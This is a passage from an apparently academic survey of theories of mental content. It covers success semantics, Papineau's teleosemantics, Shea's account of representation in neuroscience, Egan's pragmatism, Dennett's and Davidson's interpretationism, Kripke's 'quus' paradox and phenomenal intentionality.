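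Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way, so the person at the locked cupboard does have a false belief. Nanay argues that this reply fails whichever way we understand it. If the extra belief is meant to be one that people need in order to be motivated, there may be no such belief. People who thought the cupboard was locked wouldn't bother to try it, but it doesn't follow that everyone who tries it believes it is unlocked. They might only think that they have a chance, and being right about that doesn't guarantee success. If the extra belief is instead defined as whatever belief must be added for true beliefs to guarantee success, the principle becomes true by definition. Brandom had already made the same objection that the principle becomes trivial. The added belief is in effect that the action will succeed if the other beliefs are true, and with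 that belief added, the principle would hold whatever the other beliefs were about.

González de Prado Salas (2018) argues in *Still Unsuccessful* that the charge of triviality is hasty, because we can still learn what a belief is about by comparing the different actions it leads to. Suppose someone believes the water in a pot is boiling, and uses it both to cook pasta and to calibrate a thermometer to 100°C. Rotten pasta would spoil only the meal, and enough salt in the water would spoil only the calibration. Fresh pasta and salt-free water are each needed for only one of the actions, so neither is part of what she believes about the water.

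Very low air pressure, however, would lower the boiling point and make both actions fail. We could look for a third action that low pressure wouldn't affect, but something else might interfere with all three. González de Prado Salas concludes that nothing guarantees we will ever be left with just *the water is boiling*. We also can't keep adding actions indefinitely, because the comparison has to use actions the person is actually disposed to perform. Someone in the eleventh century could have had beliefs about chairs without being disposed to do anything with chairs in zero gravity.

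He argues that later versions of success semantics don't escape this problem. Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel suggested that a person who succeeds in doing something is in a position to know that nothing prevented it, and so implicitly believes this. But the principle runs into difficulty when people fail, because failing to open a cupboard doesn't put anyone in a position to know that it was unlocked.

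Simon Blackburn gave up the guarantee. On his account, a mental symbol refers to a thing if, when actions based on thoughts containing the symbol succeed, they typically do so at least partly because of something about that thing. A locked cupboard is no counterexample, because the account concerns only actions that succeed. But when someone gets the cookies, the explanation could mention the unlocked door as well as the cookies. González de Prado Salas points out that what we include in an explanation depends on what we want to know. Someone studying flight may mention the state of the air when explaining how a bird caught an insect, while someone with other interests may leave it out. He doesn't claim that this refutes Blackburn.

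Nanay's own repair drops the guarantee too, and applies only to what he calls pragmatic representations, the states that guide an action as it happens. If people put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left, and then throw a ball at a basket, they miss. After some practice they hit it, but when they take the goggles off they miss again until they readjust. Nanay argues that their beliefs about where the basket is don't change during this readjustment, so the state that guides the throw isn't a belief. His proposal is roughly that such a state represents the condition C for which

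P(success, given C) > P(success, given not-C),

whatever else is going on in the person's mind.

Too many conditions pass this test. González de Prado Salas imagines a frog in the northern hemisphere that represents a fly at a certain spot and snaps at that spot. The frog is more likely to succeed if the fly is somewhere in the northern hemisphere than if it isn't. It is also more likely to succeed if the fly is slightly to the right of the spot than if it isn't, because the frog's aim isn't perfect and a fly that isn't slightly to the right could be almost anywhere. Choosing the condition that raises the probability of success most doesn't help, since adding that there is no gust of wind would raise it further. Even if Nanay could answer this objection, his theory isn't meant to cover beliefs like Maya's.

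Papineau's theory may not do better. He could say that keeping the fridge door from sticking isn't part of the belief's function, so a stuck door doesn't make the belief false. But past trips to the fridge succeeded partly because the door opened, just as flies helped frogs partly because no crow was waiting. His view that beliefs have parts may help more. Maya's symbol for curry also occurs in her thoughts about restaurants and shopping, where fridge doors don't matter, so the condition of the door is unlikely to be part of what that symbol contributes. This doesn't guarantee that every unwanted condition will be excluded from a belief's content, but it suggests that the problem is worse for animals that can do only a few things with a representation than for people.

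The principle also has to cover people who are unsure. If Maya thinks there is probably curry in the fridge, the action she chooses may fail even if her beliefs about the world are true. Papineau replies that we should work out a belief's content from cases where the person holds it fully and the decision involves no uncertainty. This is reasonable as long as such cases exist, but the theory explains less about the content of a belief that nobody could hold with full confidence.

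### False beliefs that help

Sometimes a false belief leads to success. González de Prado Salas describes someone who thinks the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because his watch is an hour fast. In Papineau's example, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. Neither case is a problem for success semantics, on which a belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee success for every belief of that type. A wrong departure time together with a fast watch doesn't guarantee that, so the belief about the train can be false even though acting on it worked.

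A harder case is a belief that is useful *because* it is false. Suppose natural selection has disposed people to believe, before an unavoidable fight, that they won't get hurt, because those who believe this don't flinch. The belief then has the function of being present even when the person is about to be injured. If a belief's truth condition is the circumstance in which it is supposed to be present, a person's belief that he won't be hurt seems to be true even if he will be.

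Papineau answers that this belief has two functions. Like other beliefs, it has the function of guiding action so as to satisfy desires, and this function determines its content. Stopping soldiers from flinching is an additional function. To separate the two, he describes Cuthbert Coward, who would much rather be unhurt than win. If someone persuades Cuthbert that he won't be injured, he may join the battle. If he is then wounded, the belief has kept him from flinching but has led him to the injury he most wanted to avoid. It could have satisfied his desire to stay unhurt only if it had been true.

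Papineau thinks evolution gives beliefs such additional functions because satisfying a desire doesn't always help a person survive or reproduce. Cuthbert's fear of a scratch might lose him the benefits of victory, and a false belief about injury prevents this. This answer seems sound because the belief about injury takes part in decisions in the same way as any other belief. That is a reason, apart from wanting to save the theory, to let that role fix its content.

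### Can selection tell us what people want?

This depends on desires having selected functions, and Devitt doubts that each desire has one. He compares desires with hair, which presumably has a function although no particular hair does. He also points to desires that harm people, such as desires for drugs or unsafe amounts of salt and sugar. He argues that if people have a desire because satisfying it helped their ancestors reproduce, then no innate desire could work against reproduction, which he finds hard to believe.

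The objection about harmful desires is easier to answer. Papineau holds that selection gave our ancestors short-term goals, such as food, warmth and sex, because they could seldom work out what would leave them the most descendants. These goals only had to correlate reasonably well with reproductive success in the past. A desire for sugar can therefore have the function of getting people to eat sugar, even if that now makes them ill. The desire for drugs needs a different explanation, perhaps that people learn to want them because taking them is rewarding.

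New desires are harder to explain this way. To use Papineau's example, no gene spread because it made people want a new iPhone. Papineau uses Millikan's idea that a new item can derive a function from the mechanism that produced it. When a chameleon turns a shade of brown that no chameleon has turned before, for example, the colour still has the function of matching the branch. For thoughts, the mechanism is the system that builds them out of simpler concepts.

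Much depends on this reply when a desire has no effect on whether it comes true. Devitt mentions wanting to be rich and famous, which most people never become, and wanting the Redskins, an American football team, to win now and then. A fan's desire doesn't make the team win, so learning can't have kept the desire because it had that effect. The desire most plausibly gets its content from the fan's concepts of the team and of winning, which the fan also uses in beliefs that guide action, such as beliefs about when to turn on the television. But then the desire's content comes partly from beliefs. Papineau's order of explanation, from desires to beliefs, would therefore hold only for fairly basic desires, and the content of other desires would depend on concepts they share with beliefs.

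Even basic desires raise the problem of the frog's detector, because selection could have favoured hunger for leading to eating, to nutrients or to children. Devitt adds that we can describe any one of these effects in many ways, and asks which description gives the desire's content. To choose among the effects, Papineau borrows from Neander the idea that each part of a system has a function peculiar to it. If oxygen doesn't reach the muscles, the fault may lie with the heart and not the lungs, so the function peculiar to the lungs is only to put oxygen into the blood. If people have sex and don't conceive, that doesn't show a fault in their sexual desire, so Papineau concludes that the desire is for sex and not for conception or children. By the same reasoning, hunger is for eating and not for nutrients or fitness.

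But this test, applied strictly, seems to exclude eating as well. If her flatmate has finished the curry, Maya goes without, even though nothing is wrong with her desire. The desire alone may be responsible only for her trying to get some. Papineau could reply that she would get curry if everything else in her, including her beliefs, were doing its job. But on his theory a belief does its job only when it is true, and its truth condition was supposed to depend on what the desire is for.

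He accepts that beliefs and desires have interdependent functions, as hearts and lungs do, but he avoids the original circle by appealing to history. On some past occasions, desires like Maya's led her to eat curry, and those occasions help explain why she still has them. This rules out the reading on which she wants soup. It doesn't by itself show that she wants to eat curry rather than obtain the nutrients in it, because she got both on the same occasions. In *Whose purposes?*, González de Prado Salas raises a further doubt about such histories. He argues that the purposes evolution gives rise to belong to lineages, not to individual organisms or their traits, whereas we want to explain what Maya wants.

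Papineau remarks that someone can want to hold an ice cream but not eat it. We would find this out by watching what they do once they are holding it. If Maya turned down a tasteless drink with exactly the same nutrients as the curry, that would be good evidence that she was not after the nutrients. But this evidence is about how her desire now works with her beliefs, so a theory that left out her history could use it just as well.

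## Content in the explanations of neuroscience: Shea's theory and the evidence from brain stimulation

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, argues that content depends on both a system's present workings and its history. He sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states, which may need a different account, and deals with the simpler states neuroscientists use to explain behaviour. When Maya reaches for the fridge handle, for example, her brain tracks where her hand is and corrects its path without her thinking about it. Shea asks what makes a state of her brain represent her hand's position, and why describing it that way helps explain how she grasps the handle.

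### Tasks and the parts that perform them

Shea argues that three features tend to occur together in nature, and that a system with all three has representations. Such a system produces some outcome robustly, a past process has stabilised that outcome, and the system produces it through internal parts that stand in usable relations to the world.

An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant conditions. Reaching is a good example. If experimenters secretly move a target while a person's eyes are jumping towards it, the hand changes course and still reaches it. People also adapt to vision-shifting goggles like those in Nanay's example. Patients with damage to the cerebellum don't adapt, though they can still correct a reach in mid-flight. A ball that constantly shakes itself will get to the bottom of a rough crater from many starting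 points, but Shea doesn't count this as robust, because the ball's surroundings make no difference to when or how it shakes.

Natural selection can stabilise an outcome, and so can learning from feedback. Shea adds that an outcome can become stable by keeping an individual organism alive. When an *E. coli* bacterium detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, it tumbles and swims off in a random new direction. Tumbling has helped this very bacterium to survive, so it has a function that doesn't depend on the bacterium's ancestors. (On this view, a newly formed duplicate of an animal would start to acquire contentful states soon after it began to act.)

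Shea calls an outcome a task function if it is both robust and stabilised. He thinks the two properties go together because selection and learning tend to make useful outcomes more robust, often by giving an animal a way to track the conditions that matter.

Selection has stabilised the movement of Dretske's ocean bacteria towards water without oxygen. But they get there just by lining up with the magnetic field, as dead bacteria also do, and this isn't the robustness that Shea's theory demands. The theory therefore gives us no reason to say that their magnets represent anything, so the question of whether they represent north or a lack of oxygen doesn't arise.

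### Correlations that explain success

Shea uses an imaginary machine to show how internal parts get their content. The machine moves along a track and needs to recharge at a power point. One register, r, varies with the machine's position. Another, t, changed at random until the machine happened to recharge, which fixed its value. A third computes the difference

d = t − r,

and the machine moves at a speed that depends on d, stopping when d is zero.

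If the power point is 10 metres along the track, a machine at 3 metres has r = 3, t = 10 and d = 7, so it moves forward until r reaches 10. If a fault makes r read 2 metres too high, the machine stops at 8 metres and its battery runs down. We can explain this failure by saying that r misrepresented the machine's position. For Shea, explanations by content characteristically explain success by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation.

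Like Scarantino, Shea requires only that a state change the probability of the condition it carries information about, though he adds that it must do so in the same direction, and for a single reason, throughout some region. By this standard, a state carries information about many conditions that we would not count as its content. For example, if a lamp stands at one end of the track, r also correlates with the brightness of the light around the machine.

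Shea excludes brightness by comparing how each correlation would explain the machine's success. The correlation between r and brightness explains it only given the further fact that brightness varies with position, whereas the correlation between r and position explains it without that fact. Shea calls the second kind of correlation unmediated explanatory information, and on his theory a state represents the condition about which it carries such information. As a practical test, he asks which correlation would most improve the machine's performance if it were stronger. The machine would reach the power point more often if the register tracked position more closely. Tracking brightness more closely would help less, because brightness is only a rough guide to position.

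The contents also have to make sense of the whole calculation. If r, t and d all represented the distance to the power point, subtracting one from another would serve no purpose. The interpretation of the frog's single state was not limited in this way. Shea still accepts that the contents of his machine's states are not fully determinate. The machine's activity is too simple to settle whether t represents the location of a power point or of a place worth reaching.

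### Place cells and structural correspondence

The other usable relation in Shea's theory is structural correspondence, in which relations among internal states match relations among things in the world. His main example comes from the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. One cell might fire only in the top right corner of a square arena and another only halfway down the left side. Together they accurately record where the rat is, but Shea doesn't think this makes them a map, because so far each cell just correlates with a place, and cells for neighbouring places need not be next to each other in the brain.

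The case for a map depends on how the cells affect one another. Cells for nearby places tend to activate each other, and when the rat is resting or asleep they fire in sequences that match routes it has taken. Similar sequences occur just before the rat sets off, and these tend to lead to places where it has found food or seen someone put food. If f assigns a place to each cell, the correspondence is

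cells a and b activate each other ↔ places f(a) and f(b) are close together.

Suppose the rat runs through two possible routes to some food in this way, one with a sequence of four cells and one with seven, and takes the route with the shorter sequence. It is then using a relation between its cells to compare distances in the arena. On Shea's theory, the activation of one cell by another represents that two places are close together, because this correspondence helps explain how the rat gets to food from many starting points.

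The use is essential because correspondences are extremely easy to find. Vervet monkeys have alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards are usually higher than snakes, so we can define a relation among the calls that matches *higher than* among the predators. But no vervet compares one call with another to learn about height, so the relation among the calls represents nothing.

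In her review *Organization and Structure in the Service of Systematicity*, Elisabeth Camp raises the empirical question of whether rats use the correspondence. Shea, in a reply to his reviewers also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, agrees with Camp that the rat might instead store a list of pairs, each recording that it can get from one place to another. The rat could have built the list from cells that fired together, and much of the evidence from resting rats would look the same. But each entry would work like a small sentence, and the activation of one cell by another would not represent closeness. John Krakauer, another reviewer, doubts that the sequences guide the rat's behaviour. Shea points to newer evidence from humans that they do, but he concedes that it isn't conclusive. So place cells illustrate well what a structural representation would be, but it remains uncertain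 whether they are one.

### What a neural description would miss

Shea accepts that a physiologist could explain the rat's movements without mentioning places or food, just as with Dretske's bird and its pellets. He argues that such a description would miss a pattern. The rat reaches the same food after seeing the arena from many angles, and by many combinations of limb movements. These episodes have little in common when described only as signals to the eyes and contractions of the muscles, but in all of them the rat kept track of where it was and got to the food.

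He compares this to watching a teenager play a game on a phone when we can't see the screen. The thumb movements seem arbitrary until we see what is happening to the character in the game.

A rifle has no such pattern for a mechanical explanation to miss. We could say that the firing pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger, but this talk of content would only relabel steps of the mechanical explanation, because pulling the trigger moves the pin in just one way and the pin fires the bullet in just one way.

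This gives content a place in explanation, though Shea leaves open whether it is also a cause. He thinks content is at least relevant in the way that a square peg's shape is. The shape explains why the peg won't go into a round hole of the same area, even if the forces between particular bits of wood are the only causes. His theory is broader than Dretske's model, in which reward connects one indicator to one movement, because it covers many states that interact in a calculation. But the contents it assigns still depend partly on history, so it remains unclear how they could make a difference to a present movement.

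### Is the content in the brain or in the theory?

In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan (2020) objects that Shea has not found a natural fact that picks out one content. The frog's state correlates with flies, with small dark moving things and with nutritious flying objects, and each correlation is an objective fact. Shea's theory favours the last correlation because it explains the frog's feeding without appeal to a further one. But Egan thinks this explanation looks more direct only because we have already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. Using the same description for the content and the task makes the explanation easier for theorists to follow, but that can't determine what the frog represents.

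In a separate reply, Shea denies that ease is relevant. He describes a rat at a spot in a maze where there happens to be a black dot on the floor. A place cell fires, and the rat sets off in a certain direction and finds food. The cell's firing correlates with being at that spot and with being near a black dot. But this direction led to food because of where the rat was, not because of the dot. Likewise, when a frog eats a fly, the fly's being black does not help the frog survive.

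One objection is that the fly's colour did help, because the frog would not have struck at a pale fly. Shea can reply that the colour explains why the frog struck, whereas he is asking what made the strike worth repeating. This distinction seems fair and doesn't depend on anyone's interests, but it leaves more than one possible content. Shea allows that it may be unclear whether the relevant cause is that the thing was a fly or that it was nutritious and flying. The lack of poison also affected whether the strike was worth repeating, so the difficulty that Artiga raised for Millikan seems to apply here too.

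Egan also argues that the explanations work without content. In her view, we can capture the patterns Shea describes by saying that an inner state correlates with a distant condition and helps to produce a distant result. Calling the state a representation of that condition is a convenient gloss. Shea replies that we can't tell from correlations alone which outcomes count as successes, but we can from the history of stabilisation. He thinks that if Egan also accepts this history, she accepts everything he means by content and rejects only the word.

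Egan denies that the dispute is just about a word. But if content is this combination of correlation, history and use, we should be able to explain behaviour in terms of that combination without using the word "content". A chemist can explain why a kettle boils by talking only about H2O, and this doesn't show that the kettle contains no water. Egan's argument about the frog therefore matters more for a reduction. If the natural facts are compatible with several contents and scientists choose one for convenience, then the content they ascribe cannot be reduced to those facts.

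Egan has since extended her view. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she holds that people always have pragmatic reasons for ascribing content to mental states, in everyday life as well as in science. She remains a realist about vehicles, and Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call the two positions "uneasy bedfellows". Egan responds in *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies* that a guess about content can help a researcher find a vehicle without being part of what makes it that vehicle. This is plausible, since a wrong guess can also lead to a discovery. Heemskerk, in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, sees Egan's argument as a challenge to the realist claim that content does not simply come from our own interpretations.

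### Does cognitive science explain success?

Rupert (2021), in a review of Shea's book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, objects to the importance Shea gives to success. Rupert holds that cognitive scientists try to explain why people's behaviour differs from chance, whether or not anyone would call it successful. For example, after a subliminal glimpse of the word "stamp", people asked to name pieces of furniture are more likely to write "lamp". Scientists appeal to inner states to explain such effects, and also to explain why someone throws a broken can-opener across the room in frustration, but it is hard to say what would count as success in either case.

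Shea answers that he is asking which outcomes count as successes when scientists explain success by correct representation, not which behaviour cognitive science explains. He adds that a success need not be good, since an accurate representation can help someone stab a person in the heart. In the case of the word "lamp", he thinks the explanation depends on the vehicle and not on its content. These replies deal with many of Rupert's examples, and delusions even seem to support Shea's view, because in them misrepresentation leads to trouble.

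Rupert has a further worry that this reply doesn't remove. A state that gets its content from tasks at which the animal succeeds might keep that content during pointless or harmful behaviour, but only if it is still the same type of vehicle. Shea counts two states as the same type only if the system processes them in the same way. Rupert suspects that the processing in a delusion or a fit of temper is often too different for this, and that the brain puts many of its procedures together as it goes along. Shea's theory should work best for well-practised tasks such as reaching, and it is less clear how much of the rest of mental life it covers.

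### Decoding a state, using it and giving it content

When neuroscientists say that some activity represents a condition, they may be able to decode the condition from the activity, meaning that they can tell from a recording, better than chance, whether the condition holds. They may have shown that changing the activity changes behaviour in the way we would expect if the activity represented the condition. Or they may mean that the activity has the condition as its content, which on Shea's theory requires that the activity's relation to the condition helps to explain how the animal performs a stabilised task.

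Decoding shows the least, because it establishes only a correlation, which an experimenter can use but the animal's brain may not. Shea cites a 2016 experiment by Katz and colleagues on the lateral intraparietal area, part of a monkey's cortex. Researchers had widely assumed that a signal there was important, but when Katz and colleagues inactivated the area with a drug, the monkeys' behaviour did not change. This result isn't final, because a robust system may have a backup, but it shows why a recording can't establish that an animal relies on what was recorded.

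Some decoding methods do more to connect a signal with a task. In one kind of brain-imaging study, people choose repeatedly between images whose chances of bringing a reward keep changing. Researchers first work out which procedures could produce people's choices. Each procedure involves quantities such as the expected reward, or the difference between the expected and received rewards. The researchers then look for brain areas whose activity rises and falls with these quantities from trial to trial, and ask which procedure fits best. This is close to the evidence that Shea's theory requires, but it is still correlational, because an area's activity could follow the expected reward closely without affecting the choice.

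Stimulation can test whether activity has such effects. In 1990 Salzman, Britten and Newsome applied small electric currents to motion-sensitive cortex in monkeys, and in 2013 Ramirez and colleagues artificially created fear memories in mice. Such methods are useful because they separate what a state does from what normally causes it. If the state produces the same behaviour when its usual cause is absent, the behaviour doesn't depend on some other effect of that cause.

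An idealised experiment with invented numbers shows how much we can learn about content from brain stimulation. A monkey watches moving dots and earns juice by looking up if they drift upwards and down if they drift downwards. When the dots have no overall direction, it looks up 50 times in 100. When the experimenter also stimulates cells that usually fire for upward motion, it looks up 80 times in 100. The cells evidently affect the choice in the way we would expect if they represented upward motion. But we would expect the same result if they only prepared the eyes to look up. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter can train the monkey to report upward motion by looking left. If stimulating the same cells now makes it look left more often, they do not simply prepare the eyes to look up.

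Further experiments could exclude other candidates. For instance, moving the monkey's eyes relative to the screen would separate motion in the world from motion across the retina. This is an advance on the debate about frogs, and researchers can run similar tests on artificial networks. But the experiments can only separate conditions that the experimenter can vary independently, and they show what the state does now. Shea thinks the state's content depends on what the cells did during training, while Egan thinks talk of content is a gloss on the cells' causes and effects. The experiments can't decide between these views, because both would predict 80 looks in 100.

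Artificial memories raise a problem for any theory on which a memory is about the event that caused it, since the event the animal seems to remember did not happen. A defender of a theory like Shea's can say that the experimenters used cells that already had a role in recognising places or dangers, and that the new memory gets its content from those roles. The memory would be false for the same reason that the faulty register misrepresented the machine's position. The technique's success fits this explanation, but it also fits other theories on which the parts of a memory have content, including causal theories.

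Stimulation can also make the content of a desire less clear. Shea mentions rats that learn to press a lever to send a current directly to the reward centres of their brains. On his theory, pressing the lever acquires a task function through learning, even though it doesn't help the rat survive. If a desire is for whatever reinforces behaviour, as Whyte proposed for basic desires, this rat seems to want activity in its own brain. But food presumably reinforces behaviour through similar activity, so one could say the same of any hungry rat. The experiment shows that this activity has a powerful effect on behaviour, but not whether the current gives the rat something it wants or only imitates the effects of getting it.

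Maya's belief about the curry differs from all these states in ways that may matter to its content. She can draw conclusions from it, put it into words and give it up because of something her flatmate says. Shea says he doesn't know whether his theory extends to such beliefs. If the content of Maya's belief depends partly on what people around her mean by "curry", a reduction would have to include those people as well as her brain, her surroundings and her past.

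## Views on which content cannot be reduced, or need not be

The theories so far all try to explain what gives a state inside the head its content. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett start from the whole person instead. On their view, called interpretationism, Maya believes that there is curry in the fridge if that belief belongs to the interpretation that makes best sense of what she does. No single state of her brain needs to carry the belief.

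### Interpretationism

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a strategy that everyone uses to predict other people. We assume that Maya is rational, then work out what she ought to want and what she ought to believe, given what she has had the chance to notice. We predict that she will act on those beliefs to get what she wants. Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance. He holds that a system is a believer in the full sense if the strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour.

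Dennett denies that this makes Maya's beliefs depend on who is watching her. He asks us to imagine Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Earth. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials. But countless other finger movements would have had the same effect on the market, and Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern. Someone who overhears Mrs Gardner learn on the phone that the boss is coming to dinner can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle of wine. The Martians can predict this too, but only by calculating such things as where the car will slow down and so avoid a collision.

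Shea also argues that a purely physical description can miss a pattern, but he ties the pattern to particular inner states. Dennett thinks nobody can seriously doubt that people's behaviour shows the pattern. He treats it as a further claim that a roughly matching pattern in the brain, with a separate inner state for each belief, produces the pattern in behaviour. He expects some version of this further claim to turn out true, because a finite brain copes with endless new situations and a language-like code is the only good model we have of how it could. But he thinks we could give up that claim and still be sure that people have beliefs.

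One objection is that the strategy works on too many things. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, and correctly predict that it will. Dennett replies that we knew this already, so the interpretation doesn't help us predict anything new. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, proposes a stricter test. A thermostat's switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and this one mechanism covers everything we might explain by saying that the thermostat wants the room at 68. Bennett concludes that the explanation by wants is false. By contrast, an animal may get food by running, digging or swimming, in response to all sorts of sights and smells. We can see what these movements have in common only if we say that the animal does what it thinks will bring food.

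On Bennett's test, finding a single causal pathway behind a behaviour is evidence against belief. If one simple link between a fly's position and a chameleon's tongue explains every strike, the chameleon doesn't need to believe anything about the fly. Christopher Peacocke objected that an animal with only one way of catching flies might still have beliefs. Bennett replied that such an animal can pass his test if many different cues lead to the same movement.

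Papineau thinks interpretationism conflicts with any theory on which content comes from selection. Selection favours things that have effects. If talk of beliefs is only a way of saying that Maya's behaviour suits her circumstances, there is nothing for selection to favour. This shows that a teleosemanticist must reject interpretationism, but it gives interpretationists who don't accept teleosemantics no reason to change their view.

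Papineau's other argument starts from how people behave. Evolution could in principle have produced super-rational creatures that aimed only at leaving descendants, and it did produce insects, which follow fixed routines and respond little to new information. People eat chocolate even when they know it does nothing for their reproductive success, and they can work out that the new shop round the corner will sell it. He concludes that human brains really contain information about the world and goals that this information serves. The evidence supports this division between information and goals, which Dennett could accept, but it doesn't show that each belief has its own state. Papineau may not need separate states, since he allows that selection may have shaped the *ability* to form beliefs. He would then have to explain how the content of each belief comes from a system that produces thousands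 of them.

Davidson argues more directly, in *Mental Events*, that no reduction is possible. He tries to say in purely behavioural terms what it is to believe that there is life on Mars. Perhaps the believer says "Yes" on hearing "Is there life on Mars?" But that shows what he believes only if he understands English, noticed the question and meant to answer it. Each condition added to fix this uses another mental term. Davidson thinks this will always happen, because a belief affects behaviour only together with other beliefs and desires. He concludes that we can attribute beliefs to a person only as parts of a pattern, and that we have to find the person largely consistent and right. If Maya seemed to be wrong about everything, we would have no reason to say that she was wrong about curry in particular.

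He compares this with measuring length, which makes sense only if

x is longer than y, and y is longer than z → x is longer than z.

Davidson compares rationality to a rule about length: if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. If three rods seemed to break this rule, we wouldn't know what lengths to give them. Rationality plays a similar role in how we attribute beliefs but has no role in physics, so Davidson concludes that no strict laws connect the mental and the physical. He also holds that causes and effects always fall under some strict law, and that only physics has such laws. Any mental event that causes a bodily movement must therefore be a physical event, so his view is not dualist.

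A reductionist can accept much of this. The Mars example counts against defining beliefs by present behaviour, whereas Millikan and Papineau define them by what past selection favoured. It is also not obvious that a reduction needs strict laws, since Davidson himself supposes that most practical knowledge, and much of science, uses only rough ones. He is probably right that we would reject any physical definition that made people hopelessly irrational. Ryder would too, since he rejects a theory on which every thought is about Bozo the clown. A reduction has to meet this condition, but Davidson doesn't show that none can.

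### What Maya ought to mean by "plus"

Suppose that Maya has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her what 68 plus 57 is, and she says 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, where

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

If so, she should have said 5. Every sum Maya has done fits both readings, so her past use doesn't settle which one she meant. *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011) takes this example from Saul Kripke's book on Wittgenstein.

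The natural answer is that she was disposed to say 125 all along. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three objections. First, Maya's dispositions are finite, but addition covers numbers too long for her to read in a lifetime. Second, she may be disposed to make mistakes. If she regularly forgets to carry, and her dispositions fix her meaning, then she means some other function, which she always computes correctly. This is the disjunction problem in arithmetic. Third, meaning addition seems to settle what she *ought* to say, while a disposition concerns only what she *will* say. According to *Going on as one ought*, philosophers have argued about this last point largely because it bears on whether meaning and content can be reduced.

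Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, replies with an account of how insects can follow rules. A male hoverfly that chases a female turns by an amount that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate the sceptic's case with a "bent" rule, which is the same except that the fly must destroy itself at certain image speeds that no hoverfly has ever met. The bent rule fits every past successful chase. Millikan answers that fitting such rules isn't why the fly's ancestors caught females.

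The sceptic can reply that the ordinary rule also covers speeds no hoverfly has met, and that this part of the rule explains no past success either. But the ordinary rule worked because of the geometry of interception, which is the same at every speed. Likewise, adding is useful because it predicts how many things there will be when we put two groups together, and 68 boxes and 57 boxes make 125 boxes. This seems a good answer for addition, but it would be harder to give for the rules of a game, where no such regularity exists apart from what people do.

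Selection may therefore explain why 125 is the correct answer, but it doesn't yet explain why Maya ought to give it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that teleosemantic theories don't aim to derive such an "ought". A diseased heart fails to meet a descriptive standard, but it isn't doing anything forbidden.

Papineau argues, in his half of Papineau and Tanney's *Normativity and Judgement* (1999), that beliefs need no other standard. Even if human knuckles evolved for hitting people, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to hit people. He thinks truth is a descriptive property, like the speed of a car. Maya ought to answer truly if she wants the truth or if morality requires it, just as someone ought to tune a car if they want it to go fast. He admits that moral values and "oughts" based on wants also need explaining, but points out that every philosopher has that problem.

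Papineau's best example is an elderly man who avoids evidence about his risk of cancer because it would upset him. The man's belief that his risk is low may be false. If having a belief always gave people some reason to get it right, the man would be going against that reason. Papineau sees nothing wrong in what the man does, though he concedes that a determined opponent will simply disagree. He adds that animals and small children seem to have beliefs without following any norms of judgement, so a theory that requires believers to be sensitive to such norms must say that animals and small children either are sensitive to them or lack beliefs.

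This may not be the "ought" Kripke had in mind. *Going on as one ought* interprets him as concerned with whether Maya is using "plus" as her earlier uses require, not with whether she says something true. But Maya could decide to use "plus" for quus starting tomorrow. She would confuse people, and they could fairly complain, but their complaint would rest on ordinary reasons for being clear. It is hard to see what other requirement she would have broken.

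### Content from conscious experience

Uriah Kriegel, Angela Mendelovici and others hold that content comes from conscious experience, a view they call phenomenal intentionality. When Maya seems to see something brown in a plastic box, there is something it is like for her. It is hard to imagine her having exactly that experience without it seeming to her that something brown is there. Explaining this content doesn't seem to require facts about evolution or past causes. The view may also solve the distality problem, because she seems to see a box in front of her, not a pattern on her retina.

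Mendelovici argues against the reductionist's alternatives by appealing to reliable misrepresentation. She holds that we can find out what a state represents, either by introspection or from how it affects thought and behaviour, without first asking what it tracks. What a state represents may sometimes differ from what it tracks, as she and Bourget suggested against Neander with the example of colour experience. A theory on which a state represents what it tracks implies that such an experience can't be wrong every time.

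Artiga replies that teleosemantics can allow for most cases of reliable misrepresentation. On Millikan's theory, for example, a laboratory frog that encounters only pellets is wrong every time it strikes, because its ancestors' successes fix the content. But the theory rules out a state that has been wrong throughout its history, as colour experience would be on Mendelovici's account. A reductionist can doubt, however, that we learn so much from introspection. Maya can learn by introspection that the tomato looks red, but she may not learn what redness is, just as she doesn't learn that water is H2O by drinking it.

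Most of what people believe isn't conscious at any given moment. Maya still believes that Lima is the capital of Peru while she thinks about dinner. Kriegel explains the content of such states by how an ideal interpreter would understand them, and Mendelovici explains it by the contents that people are disposed to ascribe to themselves. On both accounts, experience explains less about ordinary belief than it first seemed to. The view that content comes from consciousness also doesn't by itself rule out a reduction. If consciousness reduces to something physical, this content may too, though probably not through selected functions.

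### Flowers, bacteria and Burge's objection

Tyler Burge regards representation as a real and basic kind in psychology. He thinks scientists are justified in accepting it because it helps them explain perception, and that it need not be reduced to anything else. He also thinks that reductive theories imply that there is representation in cases where it explains nothing. For example, some flowers close when the temperature falls. The effect of cold on the petals and the advantage of closing at night already explain this, so it adds nothing to say that the flower represents the approach of night.

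According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Millikan's theory arguably implies that all living things have representations. Shea's theory excludes a flower that closes only when it gets colder, because the outcome isn't robust, but a flower that also responds to changes in light barely meets the robustness condition. Many plants and bacteria would probably have representations on his theory.

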